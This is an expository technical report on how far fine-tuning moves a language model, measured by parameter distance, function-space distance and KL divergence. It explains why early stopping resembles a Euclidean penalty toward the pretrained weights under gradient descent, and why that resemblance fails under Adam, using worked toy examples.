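# Parameter distance and behavioral distance in fine-tuning

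## What fine-tuning changes and three ways to measure it

Fine-tuning further trains a neural network that has already learned from a large, general body of data. Developers use it to give a language model a new skill, a specialist vocabulary or a particular way of answering, at a small fraction of the cost of training from scratch. The new training can also damage abilities the model already had, so developers often keep the run short, reasoning that a few steps cannot take the model far from its starting point. That distance can mean the change in the numbers stored in the model, in the outputs it computes from them, or in the probabilities of what it will say. A model can change a lot by one of these measures and very little by another.

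### Weights, training steps and forgetting

Given a piece of text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. After "all" is added to the text, "the" has a probability of 0.77 as the next token, so the continuation "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The RLHF Book's *Definitions* gives the probability of a whole sequence as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The input text is called the prompt, and the text the model generates from it is called the completion.

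A language model computes the probabilities of the next token by combining the prompt with its weights, or parameters, in a fixed series of arithmetic operations. The weights are numbers, and current models have billions of them. Training changes the weights but not the operations. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model predicts the next token across an enormous corpus, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Fine-tuning, in the broad sense, is any training after pretraining. Here, "pretrained weights", written θ₀, means the weights at the start of a fine-tuning run, even if an earlier round of instruction training has already changed them.

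The two kinds of fine-tuning that matter most here are supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL). *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) gives the objectives for both. SFT trains on prompts x paired with ready-made answers y. It minimizes the average of −log π(y|x), where π(y|x) is the model's probability of giving answer y to prompt x. This raises the probability of whatever answers the dataset contains. RL trains on answers sampled from the model itself. A scoring rule gives each answer a reward, and training minimizes the average of −A(x,y)·log π(y|x), where the advantage A(x,y) is the answer's reward relative to those of other answers to the same prompt. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

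Either way, the weights change in small increments. In the notation of Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, one training step is

θᵢ₊₁ = θᵢ − ηᵢ ∇L(θᵢ)

Here L is the loss, the quantity that training minimizes, measured on a small batch of examples. The gradient ∇L gives the rate at which the loss changes as each weight increases, and the minus sign moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate η scales the size of each update. An epoch is one full pass through the training data and usually takes many steps. The displacement Δ is the final weights minus θ₀, which equals the sum of all the updates.

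Forgetting is the loss of performance on earlier abilities after training on a new task. Prashant and colleagues measure it as the rise in the model's loss on held-out examples of old tasks, while Shenfeld and colleagues look for falling scores on benchmarks unrelated to the new task. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a change in the model's outputs on prior data, which makes it nearly a distance between models. If the outputs on old data stay fixed, so does performance on that data, but the outputs can change a good deal without getting worse.

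### The case for stopping early

Early stopping means ending training before the training loss has converged. Its textbook purpose is to prevent overfitting, in which a model fits the quirks of its training examples and does worse on new ones. *Improving Generalization for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Tomasi, 2021) describes the standard version, in which training stops when the error on a separate validation set reaches its minimum, even if the training loss would keep falling. With language models, a short fixed training budget is common. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (Sun and Raskutti, 2026) puts the usual convention at two to five epochs.

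Fine-tuning supplies a second reason to stop early, because the starting point is worth something. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, observed that ordinary fine-tuning has only two devices for retaining what a network learned earlier: it starts from the pretrained weights and it stops early. They described early stopping as an implicit bias toward the initial solution, and went on to propose an explicit one, a loss term that grows with the squared distance from θ₀. (Under some conditions the two amount to nearly the same thing.)

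The intuition is that fewer fine-tuning steps change the weights less, and that smaller changes to the weights preserve more of the pretrained behavior. These are separate claims, and either can be false while the other is true.

For the first there is a short proof. Khapra, in *CS7015 (Deep Learning)*, a set of lecture slides, writes the current weights as the initial weights minus the learning rate times the sum of all gradients so far. If no gradient is longer than G, then after t steps

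‖θₜ − θ₀‖ ≤ η · t · G

The number of steps therefore limits the distance only in combination with the learning rate and G. If G is 1, a run of 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001 can move the weights at most 0.01. A run of 100 steps at 0.0001 has the same limit, because its learning rate is ten times higher. Tomasi makes the point more loosely, saying that stopping early keeps the search near the initial weights, but that how near is hard to predict because it depends on the progress made at each iteration.

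The inequality also gives only an upper bound. Successive updates can partly cancel, so a long run may finish closer to θ₀ than a short one that moved steadily in one direction. Step count is a fair guide to distance within a single run at a steady learning rate, but not across runs with different settings. The proof assumes that each update is the gradient times the learning rate. Most developers use optimizers, chiefly Adam, that rescale the gradient first, so G would have to bound the norm of the rescaled gradient instead.

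People more often leave the second claim unargued. *RAFT* (2026), which proposes a method for fine-tuning on specialist domains, is unusually open about it. The paper argues that a smaller distance from the original weights suggests fine-tuning has overwritten less pretrained knowledge, though it grants that weight distance is not the only factor in forgetting. Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording had already warned in *Measuring and Regularizing Networks in Function Space* (2018) that a change in parameters might be a poor proxy for a change in the function a network computes. They complained that researchers gave priority to parameters without having tested the correspondence.

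A theorem by Prashant and colleagues joins the two claims and makes it easy to see where the difficulty sits. They assume that the inputs, the weights and the derivatives of the network's activation functions all stay within fixed bounds. Under plain gradient descent, a step then changes the log-probability of an old-task answer by at most a constant times the length of the step, plus a smaller term in the length squared. The length of the step is the learning rate times the length of the gradient, and the gradient's length is itself at most a constant times the square root of the current loss. Putting these together, one step can raise the old-task loss by no more than

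C₁ · η · √L + C₂ · η² · L

Adding up the steps gives an upper bound on total forgetting, and stopping sooner lowers that bound because the sum has fewer terms. This formalizes the intuition well, but the second claim depends entirely on the constants, which measure how strongly the model's outputs respond to its weights. The theorem establishes that these constants exist but doesn't give their values, and Prashant and colleagues don't try to show that the bound is tight. If C₁ is very large, the model could forget a lot even if its weights barely move.

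### Three distances

The simplest measure is parameter distance, the size of the displacement. In its usual Euclidean form it is the square root of the sum of squared changes over all n weights:

‖Δ‖ = √(Δ₁² + Δ₂² + … + Δₙ²)

Anyone with both sets of weights can compute this by subtraction, without running either model. Other measures of the size of Δ differ in how much they count a few large changes relative to many small ones.

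Function-space distance compares what the two models compute. Run both on the same inputs, take the difference between their numerical outputs on each, and average:

D = √( average over x of |f(x; θ) − f(x; θ₀)|² )

Benjamin and colleagues define the average over a distribution of inputs and estimate it from a finite sample, which only requires running the two networks. The outputs could be the final probabilities or the raw scores that a language model converts into probabilities, and the choice affects the result.

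The third measure treats the outputs as probabilities and compares them by their ratios. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the pretrained model's distribution π₀ and the fine-tuned model's distribution π is

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = average over x of Σ π₀(y|x) · log( π₀(y|x) / π(y|x) )

where the sum runs over the possible answers y. It equals zero when the two models assign identical probabilities on the chosen prompts, and it grows when the fine-tuned model makes improbable something that the pretrained model would often have said. Swapping the two models in the formula generally gives a different number, so a reported KL means little without its direction. In what follows the logarithms are natural ones.

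Unlike parameter distance, function-space distance and KL are averages over inputs, so they depend on which inputs are chosen. Shenfeld and colleagues average the KL over prompts from the new task, which a developer always has available. Marek and colleagues compute it on text that stands in for the earlier training data, either real pretraining text or samples that the model generates. The formula is the same, but the two values can differ widely, since a model may change a great deal on chemistry problems and barely at all on general prose, or the reverse. A low value is evidence about the inputs in the average, and about other inputs only to the extent that they resemble them.

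Parameter distance is convenient because it gives one number per pair of models, and no one can make that number look better by picking favorable prompts. But it doesn't show which inputs the change in parameters affects, or whether it affects any.

### A model with two weights

The three measures can differ widely even in a model small enough to check by hand. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and its output is y = a·b·x. Its pretrained weights are a = 1 and b = 1, so its output equals its input.

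If the weights move to a = 10 and b = 0.1, the displacement is (9, −0.9). Its length is √(81 + 0.81), or about 9.04, which is more than six times the length of the original weight vector. But 10 × 0.1 is still 1, so the output still equals the input for every x.

If a instead rises from 1 to 1.1 and b stays fixed, the displacement has length 0.1, about ninety times shorter than before, and every output grows by 10 percent.

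To bring in KL, suppose the model chooses between two tokens, "yes" and "no", and the probability of "yes" is 1/(1 + e⁻ʸ). The small move raises this probability from 0.731 to 0.750 at x = 1, and from 0.99995 to 0.99998 at x = 10.

| New weights (a, b) | Parameter distance | Output change at x = 1 | KL at x = 1 | Output change at x = 10 | KL at x = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0.1) | 9.04 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
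| (1.1, 1) | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.00097 | 1.0 | 0.000017 |

The first move is much larger than the second in parameter distance, but it is zero on both behavioral measures. In the second row, the two behavioral measures disagree. Going from x = 1 to x = 10 makes the output change ten times bigger but the KL nearly sixty times smaller, because the model already assigned "yes" a probability close to 1, and raising it further hardly changes the distribution of answers. At x = 0 both behavioral measures would be zero, so a tester who used only that input would conclude that nothing had changed.

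Real networks allow trades similar to the one between a and b. Many use the ReLU activation, which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. According to *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026), such a network computes the same function if you multiply all the weights entering a hidden unit, and its bias, by any positive number and divide the weights leaving it by the same number. Each hidden unit can be rescaled independently. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2024) points out that rescaling one of two networks can make the parameter distance between them arbitrarily large without changing the difference in their outputs. Its analysis leaves out attention, the mechanism by which language models relate tokens to one another,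 but attention permits a similar trade. In the formulas of Sun and Raskutti, attention scores depend on the product of a "query" matrix and a "key" matrix, so multiplying one by ten and dividing the other by ten leaves the scores unchanged.

Training does not necessarily make such moves. Gradient descent with very small steps keeps a² − b² constant in the two-weight model, so it cannot get from (1, 1), where the difference is 0, to (10, 0.1), where it is 99.99. If the task requires outputs 10 percent larger, gradient descent raises both weights to about 1.049. This is a displacement of 0.069, the smallest that produces those outputs.

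## Why stopping gradient descent early resembles a Euclidean penalty

The explicit bias that Li and colleagues proposed is a Euclidean penalty centered on the pretrained weights. It adds to the training loss the term

(α/2) · ‖θ − θ₀‖²

where α sets the price of distance. They called it L²-SP, with SP for "starting point". A layer created for the new task has no pretrained values to return to, so they pulled its weights toward zero, with a separate strength.

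To test it, they fine-tuned image classifiers for 9,000 steps on tasks such as telling dog breeds apart. Penalties centered on θ₀ gave higher accuracy than ordinary weight decay, which has the same formula with zero in place of θ₀. Every run had the same number of steps, so the explicit penalty had a benefit that limiting the steps did not provide. The size of that benefit is hard to say, because weight decay pulls weights away from their pretrained values, and some of the gain may come from removing that pull.

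Early stopping and the Euclidean penalty are nearly interchangeable when the loss is simple enough, and a little algebra shows why. They are not interchangeable in a deep network.

### One direction at a time

Suppose the loss is quadratic in the displacement. Along a single direction, it is ½λ(Δ − Δ*)², where Δ* is the displacement that minimizes the loss and λ is the curvature, which measures how steeply the loss rises on either side of the minimum. The larger λ is, the more tightly the fine-tuning data constrain the displacement in that direction.

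Gradient descent starts at Δ = 0. The gradient is λ(Δ − Δ*), so a step at learning rate η closes a fraction ηλ of the remaining gap and leaves 1 − ηλ of it. After t steps, the fraction of the way covered is

1 − (1 − ηλ)ᵗ

This assumes that ηλ is below 1. Above 1 each step overshoots the minimum, and above 2 training diverges.

Now drop the step limit and add the penalty. The minimum of ½λ(Δ − Δ*)² + ½αΔ² lies where λ(Δ − Δ*) + αΔ = 0, so the fraction covered is

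λ / (λ + α)

When ηλt is small, the first fraction is roughly ηλt and the second is roughly λ/α. They agree if α = 1/(ηt), so doubling the number of steps is like halving the penalty. With this α, both fractions approach 1 when ηλt is large. In between, gradient descent moves further than the penalized solution. At ηλt = 1, gradient descent with small steps has covered 63 percent of the distance, compared with 50 percent under the penalty. The gap is largest at about 20 percentage points.

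With many weights, a suitable rotation of the axes turns a quadratic loss into a sum of one-direction terms like this one, where each new axis is a combination of weights. Rotation doesn't change Euclidean lengths, so the penalty splits up along the same axes, and gradient descent moves along each axis independently. Adam doesn't, because its early updates resemble sign descent, which moves every individual weight by the same amount.

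The resemblance depends little on the usual textbook assumptions of zero initial weights and a constant learning rate. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (Sonthalia, Lok and Rebrova, 2024) derives the exact path of gradient descent from any starting point under any learning-rate schedule. The fraction of the initial gap that remains in a direction is the product of the factors (1 − ηᵢλ) over all steps. If the steps are small, this product depends almost entirely on the sum of the learning rates, so that sum replaces ηt for a run with warmup or decay.

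### Two directions

In this example, the loss has curvature 10 in one direction and 0.1 in the other, with its minimum at displacement (1, 1). The learning rate is η = 0.05.

| Steps | Gradient descent reaches | Matching α | Penalty reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.500, 0.005) | 20 | (0.333, 0.005) |
| 10 | (0.999, 0.049) | 2 | (0.833, 0.048) |
| 100 | (1.000, 0.394) | 0.2 | (0.980, 0.333) |
| 1,000 | (1.000, 0.993) | 0.02 | (0.998, 0.833) |

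After ten steps, gradient descent has nearly reached the minimum in the strong direction and covered 5 percent of the distance in the weak one. The penalty gives almost the same result in the weak direction but leaves the model farther from the minimum in the strong one. Either way, the model has learned most of what it can from the data, and the loss has fallen from 5.05 to 0.05 under gradient descent and to 0.18 under the penalty.

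Early stopping and the Euclidean penalty both hold back movement in directions that the fine-tuning data determine weakly and allow nearly all of it in strongly determined ones, rather than shrinking the whole displacement by a common factor. This protects well against fitting noise, which does the most damage in the weak directions. It protects less reliably against forgetting, because the curvatures come from the new task's loss. Even if an old ability depends on the strong direction, ten steps are enough to move the parameters to the new optimum along it.

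The example also shows why the center of the penalty matters. Suppose the weight along the weak direction starts at 3 and the new data favor 4. With α = 2, a penalty centered on the pretrained value gives 3.05. Centering it on zero gives 0.19, which discards the pretrained value even though the new data provide almost no evidence about the weight in this direction.

One can make the correspondence exact by letting the penalty vary with direction. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2019), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, showed that each step of gradient descent lands on the exact solution of a penalized problem, with a penalty of

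α(λ) = λ · (1 − ηλ)ᵗ / (1 − (1 − ηλ)ᵗ)

in a direction of curvature λ. For the ten-step run this comes to 1.95 in the weak direction and 0.01 in the strong one. Early stopping is thus a Euclidean penalty with most of the charge on strong directions removed. Sonthalia and colleagues proved a converse: gradient descent can reproduce the plain penalty exactly, even in one step, but only with a separate learning rate for each direction. Here the rates would be 1/12 and 1/2.1. Nobody would train this way, since it requires knowing the directions in advance.

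### How close the match is

The comparison is most precise for ridge regression, which is linear regression with a Euclidean penalty on its coefficients. Ali and colleagues proved that early-stopped gradient descent has at most 1.69 times the risk of ridge regression with α = 1/t. Risk here is the expected squared error of the estimated coefficients, and t is now training time (steps multiplied by learning rate). The bound holds at every stopping time and for any set of input features. It requires that the outcomes are a linear function of the features plus noise of constant variance, and that the steps are infinitesimally small.

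The bound of 1.6862 follows from the two fractions. Error comes partly from signal the model hasn't yet learned and partly from noise it has already fitted. Gradient descent always leaves less signal unlearned than the matching penalty does. It fits more noise, but the fraction it fits is never more than 1.2985 times the penalty's, so its error from noise is at most the square of that ratio, 1.6862, times the penalty's. For predictions on new inputs, the proof covers only the average over possible true coefficients, with no direction favored.

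In practice the match can be tighter. In a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 features, the worst ratio was 1.22. Pairing solutions of equal length instead lowered it to 1.005, so two models at the same distance from the starting point were almost equally good, whether early stopping or the penalty had kept them there.

The bound does not hold in reverse. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) proved in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* that on some problems ridge regression, even at its best setting, is far worse than early stopping, by a factor that grows as a power of the number of examples. The likely reason, visible in the table, is that ridge regression needs a small penalty to get the strong direction right, and a small penalty lets noise into the weak directions. The trade-off is milder for gradient descent because its gap in a strong direction shrinks exponentially. Averaged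 over true coefficients with no favored direction, well-tuned ridge regression is still slightly better, by at most 22 percent according to Ali and colleagues. These results are for gradient descent on the full dataset. Wu and colleagues found that a single pass of stochastic gradient descent, which uses one example at a time, can be much better or much worse than this, depending on the problem. Fine-tuning in small batches for a few epochs matches neither case exactly.

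Language models train on log-probabilities, so logistic regression, which predicts the probability of one of two answers, is a closer comparison than squared error. Its loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped, and smooth, meaning that its curvature never exceeds some limit. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) bounds the difference between the two solutions for every loss of this kind. If the learning rate is at most one over the curvature limit and α = 1/(ηt), their displacements point within 45 degrees of each other, and the gradient-descent displacement is between 0.585 and 3.415 times as long as the penalized one. These are worst-case bounds. After ten steps in the two-direction example, the angle is about half a degree and the ratio is 1.20.

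A lemma in the same paper implies that, at any point in training on a convex loss, gradient descent is at most twice as far from θ₀ as the nearest parameters that achieve the same training loss.

Late in training, the solutions from gradient descent and the Euclidean penalty can become less similar. With more parameters than examples, logistic regression can fit every label, and gradient descent then keeps lowering the loss by increasing the weights without limit. Under a common condition on the data, the distance between the two solutions shrinks to zero, but in a counterexample with only two data points it grows forever, though extremely slowly. Stopping early also matters because the growing weights push predicted probabilities toward 0 and 1 even when the labels are noisy. With a well-chosen stopping time, the probabilities approach the true ones as the dataset grows. In the proof, however,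 that time depends on the true coefficients, which a developer doesn't have.

### When fine-tuning is nearly linear

A neural network is not a linear model, but for a small enough displacement it behaves like one:

f(x; θ₀ + Δ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + J(x)Δ

Here J(x) is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its weights, evaluated at θ₀. If J(x) stays fixed during fine-tuning, then fine-tuning is a regression with features J(x) and coefficients Δ. With squared loss, the curvatures λ are the eigenvalues of the average of JᵀJ over the fine-tuning examples, and the whole derivation applies. With the usual log-probability loss, the problem is convex in Δ, so the 45-degree result applies.

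Fine-tuned weights stay near θ₀ partly for a reason unrelated to early stopping. A model with billions of weights and a few thousand training examples has many directions in which the loss has zero curvature. Gradient descent never moves along them, so if it runs to convergence on squared loss, it finds the shortest displacement from θ₀ that fits the data.

Whether real fine-tuning is in this regime has to be tested empirically. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) cites proofs of the approximation for infinitely wide networks with random initial weights, but only experimental support for pretrained language models. Researchers usually expect the approximation to hold because fine-tuning moves the weights so little, and *Toward a Holistic Approach to Continual Model Merging* (2025) repeats this reasoning. But how small the movement must be depends on how fast the Jacobian changes, which can't be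 determined from the length of the displacement.

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) carried out the first careful test of the linear approximation on language models in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. Under this approximation, a training step on one example changes the output on another in proportion to the inner product of their Jacobians. These inner products make up the neural tangent kernel. Fine-tuning shows "kernel behavior" when the linear approximation holds and the kernel stays roughly constant. Malladi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small model that fills in missing words, on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per label. Eight of the tasks consistently showed kernel behavior.

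The wording of the prompt made a large difference. For movie reviews, a prompt such as "It was [great/terrible]" turns classification into the fill-in-the-blank problem used in pretraining. With 16 examples per label, the fixed kernel then scored 88.3 percent on one sentiment task, against 89.0 for fine-tuning. On a question-sorting task whose prompt was a bare colon, it scored 56.0 against 80.3. Malladi and colleagues attribute this to how much the model has to change, since a small adjustment is enough if it can nearly do the task already. The learning rate also matters, because although the kernel could solve a news-topic task, the best Adam runs used a larger rate and left the linear regime.

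The test for linearity was lenient. A task passed if the linearized model recovered at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning, so fine-tuning could still have involved a good deal of nonlinear change on the tasks that passed. The models and datasets were also tiny by current standards.

Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, used a penalty toward θ₀ to keep training near-linear. Their bound on the displacement from θ₀ grows in proportion to training time without the penalty, but levels off at a value proportional to 1/α with it. They also bound the difference in outputs between the fine-tuned model and its linearized version, assuming squared loss, gradient descent, and limits on how fast the outputs and the Jacobian can change near θ₀. This second bound keeps growing with training time even under the penalty.

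For the experiments they trained RoBERTa-base with AdamW, a variant of Adam, and with LoRA, which freezes the pretrained matrices and trains small ones added to them. They applied the pull toward θ₀ only when moving back would also lower the training loss, so it was weaker than L²-SP. On SST-2, a sentiment task, they found the following:

| Penalty strength | Displacement | Output difference from linearized model | Accuracy (%) |
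|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.519 | 2.791 | 91.6 |
| 0.1 | 1.589 | 3.397 | 92.4 |
| 1 | 0.520 | 3.217 | 92.8 |
| 10 | 0.336 | 2.303 | 91.2 |
| 50 | 0.292 | 1.712 | 89.3 |

A smaller displacement doesn't guarantee a better linear approximation, even within one experiment. Increasing the penalty from zero to 0.1 cut the displacement by more than a third, but the model became less linear. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues interpret the results as showing that a stronger penalty keeps the model closer to its linearization, which is true for the stronger penalties in the table.

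Their analysis covers only fine-tuning with the explicit penalty. They suspect that ordinary fine-tuning sometimes has the same regularizing effect, but they leave the proof to future work. Their theorems therefore can't justify treating a short, unpenalized run as linear.

### When the Jacobian changes

In the two-weight model y = a·b·x, the Jacobian at x = 1 is (b, a), so it changes whenever the weights do. When gradient descent starts from (1, 1) and raises the output by 10 percent, the Jacobian changes by only 5 percent. The linear approximation predicts that both weights will be 1.05, close to the actual 1.049.

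Now start from (0.01, 0.01) with a target output of 1 and squared loss. The curvature at the start is only 0.0002, so the linear formula predicts hardly any progress. But as both weights grow, so does the Jacobian, and training speeds up until the Jacobian is a hundred times its original size. With small steps, the outputs are:

| Training time ηt | Linear formula | Gradient descent | Penalty with α = 1/(ηt) |
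|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0007 | 0.04 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.0021 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

At time 3, the penalized solution is two-thirds of the way to the target, while gradient descent has barely moved. The penalty depends only on the distance to the target, but gradient descent also has to cross the nearly flat region in between. It then covers most of the distance in a short time. Stopping slightly earlier or later during that period gives a very different model, and no smooth conversion between steps and α describes this behavior.

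Pretrained weights are not all close to zero, so this is an extreme case. In a large network, though, a changing Jacobian also rotates the directions, so progress along one affects the others. A direction that was weak at θ₀ can become strong during training. The loss may also no longer be convex, so gradient descent and the penalized optimization can end up in different basins. The bound η·t·G on the distance traveled still holds, because its proof doesn't assume linearity, but the curvatures at θ₀ no longer determine which directions early stopping restricts.

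## Why the resemblance fails under Adam

Early stopping resembles a Euclidean penalty under gradient descent because each step is proportional to the gradient, so a weight with a small gradient moves slowly. Adam removes most of that proportionality by scaling each weight's step according to that weight's recent gradients, which makes steps nearly equal in size across weights early in training. Stopping early still limits how far each weight can move, but it no longer concentrates movement in the directions that the fine-tuning data determine strongly.

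### The update, line by line

Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, gave the algorithm its standard form. For each weight, Adam keeps two running averages, m and v. If g is the weight's current gradient, step t is

m ← β₁·m + (1 − β₁)·g

v ← β₂·v + (1 − β₂)·g²

m̂ = m / (1 − β₁ᵗ)

v̂ = v / (1 − β₂ᵗ)

θ ← θ − η · m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

The first line averages the gradient over roughly the last ten steps at the default β₁ = 0.9. The second averages the squared gradient over roughly the last thousand steps at the default β₂ = 0.999. Both averages start at zero, so they are too small at first, and the third and fourth lines scale them up, a step called bias correction. The last line updates the weight, with a constant ε, by default 10⁻⁸, to prevent division by zero.

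At the first step m is 0.1·g, and dividing by 1 − 0.9 turns it back into g. In the same way v̂ becomes g². The update is therefore

η · g / (|g| + ε)

which is almost exactly η times the sign of the gradient. A weight with a gradient of 0.01 moves 0.999999η. A weight with a gradient of 0.000001, ten thousand times smaller, moves 0.99η. The size of the gradient matters only when it is close to ε: at 0.00000001, the weight moves 0.5η.

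If the gradient stays constant, m̂ equals g and √v̂ equals |g| at every later step too, so the weight keeps moving by η. Steps are usually η or smaller, but they can be larger. Kingma and Ba give a maximum of about 3.2η at the default settings, for a weight whose gradient was zero until now. A gradient that grows by 11 percent a step for long enough can produce even larger steps, up to 7.3η.

Multiplying the loss by 100 multiplies both m̂ and √v̂ by 100, and the factor cancels except for the effect of ε. Adam therefore follows almost the same path, whereas a gradient descent step from the same point would be 100 times longer. With α fixed, the larger loss also moves the penalized solution closer to the new task's minimum, but it barely changes Adam's position after t steps. A formula for α that uses only the learning rate and the number of steps, such as α = 1/(ηt), therefore can't make the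 penalized solution match Adam's position at both loss scales.

### A box instead of a ball

The two-direction example had curvatures of 10 and 0.1, a minimum at displacement (1, 1) and a learning rate of 0.05. If each direction corresponds to a single weight, the initial gradients have magnitudes 10 and 0.1. Sign descent still moves both weights by 0.05 per step, reaching (0.5, 0.5) after ten steps.

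| Method | Displacement | Length | Loss (5.05 at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, 10 steps | (0.999, 0.049) | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Sign descent, 10 steps | (0.500, 0.500) | 0.71 | 1.26 |
| Adam with default settings, 10 steps | (0.488, 0.488) | 0.69 | 1.33 |
| Lowest loss within a distance of 0.71 | (0.707, 0.024) | 0.71 | 0.48 |

Adam treats the two weights identically here because their gradients differ only by a constant factor, which cancels.

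A Euclidean penalty selects the point with the lowest loss in a ball around θ₀, shown in the last row of the table. Sign descent reaches the point with the lowest loss in a box, where no single weight may change by more than 0.5. That point is about twenty times farther along the weak direction. Half of its squared displacement is in that direction, which accounts for only 1 percent of the fall in the loss. If an old ability depends on the weight in that direction, changing it this much could damage the ability for almost no gain on the new task.

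Allerbo (2023), in *Fast Robust Kernel Regression through Sign Gradient Descent with Early Stopping*, proved that for linear regression, sign descent stopped at time t gives exactly the solution that minimizes squared error within the box where no coefficient exceeds t in absolute value (a limit of t on the maximum norm). The proof assumes infinitesimally small steps, coefficients that start at zero and uncorrelated input features. Each coefficient then moves at constant speed until it reaches its best value, and stays there. This matches the constrained solution, in which every coefficient takes its best value or the nearest value the limit allows. For fine-tuning, the displacement Δ takes the place of the coefficients, as long as the linear approximation holds.

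Allerbo extends the result to Adam, which is the same as sign descent when the steps are infinitesimal, apart from the ε term. The match isn't exact when features are correlated. Allerbo argues from continuity that the solutions stay very similar unless the correlations are very large. The paper gives small synthetic examples, but no bound like the factor of 1.69 for ridge regression. The argument is hard to apply to large models, because if a model has more weights than the training data have target values, the effects of its weights on the outputs can't all be uncorrelated.

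Correlation matters even with two weights. If the example is rotated by 45 degrees, the strong direction raises both weights together, and the weak one raises the first while lowering the second. Gradient descent follows the same path as before, only rotated. In sign descent, the strong direction now determines the sign of both gradients. Ten steps move the model 0.71 along the strong direction and not at all along the weak one, and the loss is 0.48, about as low as in the ball. The endpoint is still the best point in the box, but a box, unlike a ball, extends farther in some directions than in others. Whether stopping Adam early holds back the weakly determined directions therefore depends on how those directions line up with individual weights.

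### How far 7 billion weights move

The bound η·t·G from the start of the report is easier to use with Adam because the length of the rescaled gradient is nearly known. If each of n weights moves by η, one step has Euclidean length η√n. For a model with 7 billion weights and a learning rate of 0.00001, this is about 0.84. A gradient descent step at the same learning rate, with a gradient of length 1, would have length 0.00001.

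The distance after 200 steps depends on how consistently each weight moves in one direction. If every weight keeps moving in the same direction, the distance is 200 × 0.84, or about 167. If the sign of each weight's update is random at every step, the movements partly cancel and the distance grows with the square root of the number of steps, reaching about 12. In either case, no weight moves more than 0.002.

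Both figures are idealized, since real Adam steps are smaller. *AdaMuon* (2025), which proposes a new optimizer, takes 0.2 as the typical root-mean-square size of Adam's update before it is multiplied by the learning rate. At that size, a step would be about 0.17 long instead of 0.84, and 200 steps could cover at most 33.

Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2024), in *Analyzing & Reducing the Need for Learning Rate Warmup in GPT Training*, provide a formula that explains a value of this size. If gradients are pure noise with mean zero, averaging them shrinks m while leaving v unaffected, and after the first steps the typical update is

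η · √((1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁))

or 0.23η at β₁ = 0.9.

| Assumption | Length of one step | Distance after 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Every weight moves η, signs persist | 0.84 | 167 |
| Every weight moves η, signs are random | 0.84 | 12 |
| Updates of 0.2η, all in the same direction | 0.17 | 33 |
| Pure noise, with averaging | 0.19 after the first steps | about 12 |

The second and fourth rows match because averaging shortens each step but also makes neighboring steps more alike, and the two effects nearly cancel. Actual runs should therefore fall well below 167. But the value of 0.2 comes from pretraining, and fine-tuning on a small, uniform dataset may produce more consistent gradients. Decaying the learning rate to zero during the run also shortens every distance in the table. Even in the random case, the distance is far from zero, so the weights can keep drifting after the model's behavior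 has settled.

### When Adam stops resembling sign descent

The gap between 0.84 and 0.17 is itself evidence that Adam soon departs from sign descent. The main reason is that gradients from small batches are noisy. Suppose a weight's gradient has mean μ and its noise has standard deviation s. Then m̂ averages about μ, √v̂ is about √(μ² + s²), and the weight moves on average by

η · μ / √(μ² + s²)

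per step. With little noise this is η, as in sign descent. With noise ten times larger than the mean it is 0.1η. When noise dominates, the average movement is close to ημ/s, which is proportional to the gradient again. Adam then resembles gradient descent with a separate learning rate, η/s, for each weight. It does hold some weights back, but according to how much their gradients vary from batch to batch, which is different from how strongly the data determine them.

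Noise takes several steps to have this effect. At the first step there is nothing to average, so every weight moves by the full η. Under the pure-noise formula, the typical step falls to 0.33η by the tenth step and is within about 10 percent of 0.23η after about twenty. Kosson and colleagues saw a large early spike in update length when they trained a 124-million-weight GPT-2 model without warmup, and traced it mainly to the bias correction of m. St John (2021) had already proposed dropping that correction in *AdamD*, which would cut the first step to a tenth of its size. The usual remedy is warmup, in which the learning rate rises gradually from near zero. It shortens the early steps, which are most like sign descent, but leaves them just as similar to sign descent because it scales every weight's movement by the same factor.

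The long averaging window of v also matters in short runs. Suppose a weight's gradient falls to a tenth of its initial size after 20 steps and stays there. At step 200, v̂ still includes the large early gradients, so Adam moves the weight by about 0.3η, while sign descent would move it by η.

The constant ε rarely has much influence. If a gradient of length 1 is spread evenly over 7 billion weights, each component is about 0.000012, more than a thousand times the default ε. If ε were much larger than the gradients, the update would be close to (η/ε)·m̂, which is gradient descent with momentum.

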